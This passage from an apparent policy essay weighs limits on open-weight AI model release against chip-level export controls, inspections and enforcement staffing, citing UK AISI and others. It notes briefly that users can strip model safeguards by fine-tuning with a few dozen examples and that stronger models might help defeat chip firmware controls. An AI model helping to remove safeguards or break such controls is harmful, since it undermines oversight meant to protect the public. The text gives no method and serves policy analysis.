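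A common objection is that such a review is pointless because users can strip out the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove safeguards from hosted models, for example by fine-tuning them. They can, but the comparison is weak because a provider can cut off a customer who does this, while the developer of a downloaded model can't. He has a better reply to the objection that nobody could enforce a ban. He argues that most people get large models from a few websites or run them on big cloud services, and that US law can reach those services. Ordinary companies would stop using a prohibited model even if some criminals kept it. He concedes that US law can't reach foreign companies and data centres, and proposes cooperation with China.

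Others focus on making open models safer before release. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* rates two measures as among the most important. The first is to filter harmful material out of the training data. In joint research, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting later misuse training as defences added afterwards, which users can often undo in minutes with a few dozen examples. The second is to let auditors modify the model as an attacker would and measure the worst result. UK AISI says no current method gives hard guarantees.

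*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiered release conditions that are stricter for more capable models and allow open release only where there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by the same authors, describes how OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss by training it to perform malicious tasks before deciding to publish it. DeepSeek and Alibaba then released similar models without presenting comparable tests. A shared standard would prevent one developer from publishing a model that another considers too dangerous, but only if developers in different countries adopted it.

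American restrictions could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

China may restrict its own models first. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list and immediately required exporters to register any transfers of them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft would cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models in the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Foreigners could still use certain hosted services.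 Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November.

Chinese developers were already becoming more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without weights. If this continues, open models may fall further behind hosted ones. But China's rules would restrict what leaves the country, so they might not stop a Chinese company from using the best Chinese models on diverted chips.

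Protecting chip controls seems a weak reason to limit open release. Existing models such as GLM-5.3 would remain available, and the best-resourced attackers don't need them. Filtering hacking material out of training data would probably leave much of the relevant knowledge in place, because studying a chip's firmware takes the same skills as writing it. Limits might keep some hobbyists from finding a reusable way around the controls. However, the stronger arguments for review and safeguards concern other dangers, such as attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons, and decisions about open release should depend mainly on those.

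### What the alternatives cost

Governments can also make chips harder to attack, inspect them more often, or rely less on chip controls.

| Response | Helps most against | Main costs | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder chips | Physical tampering and lasting flaws in circuits | Design work, customers' trust, risk of faulty shutdowns | Years, and longer for old chips to leave service |
| Inspections and a registry | Missing chips and visible tampering | Staff, access to sites, confidentiality | About a year for some measures |
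| Limits on open release | Small groups without a strong model of their own | Research, competition, defenders' access | Months to years, with no effect on published models |
| Less reliance on chip controls | Failure of any single control | More investigators, fewer automatic checks | Gradual |

Estimates of how soon chips that are harder to tamper with could arrive differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts tamper-proof chips one to five years away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, a total of five and a half to eight years. On that estimate, a programme that started in December 2026 would reach wide use between mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari warns that chip production may be spread across more companies by then, which would make it harder to require any design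 everywhere.

Loss of trust could be a bigger drawback of chip-level controls than the engineering expense. CSIS cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, a US-backed encryption chip that gave the government access to the keys. It provoked a backlash abroad, and foreign companies used it to promote their own products. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied building any. A tracking function may cause less alarm than an off-switch, but foreign customers might still prefer a supplier whose chips have neither.

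Inspections and registries are easier to start. IAPS lists several ways of verifying chip exports that governments could introduce within about a year. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use but hard to do at scale. Random sampling makes inspection more manageable when the chips are in a few large data centres, but it helps less when they are spread across thousands of small sites.

Relying less on chip-level controls would mean spending more on people to enforce export rules. CSIS recommends more investigators at the Commerce Department's export office, staff posted to the countries that chips pass through, and checks on who rents computing power. These measures don't depend on a chip's security, so a better language model would not directly weaken them. But very large shipments have already gotten past investigators. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the aim should be to find and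 disrupt large smuggling rings, since stopping all smuggling is impossible.

Location checks suit this modest aim, because they can produce useful leads even if some smugglers evade them. A government takes a much larger risk if it permits more exports because it trusts an off-switch. Suppose it allows 100,000 extra chips into a country it would otherwise exclude. If each chip independently had a 5% chance of being unlocked, the government should expect to lose control of about 5,000. If instead there were a 5% chance of a reusable break that unlocked every chip, the average loss would be the same, but the government might lose control of all 100,000 at once. Open-weight models mainly add to the risk of a reusable break, so a government that eases export limits because of a chip control should do so gradually and keep a second safeguard, such as random inspections, that would still work if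 the firmware failed.
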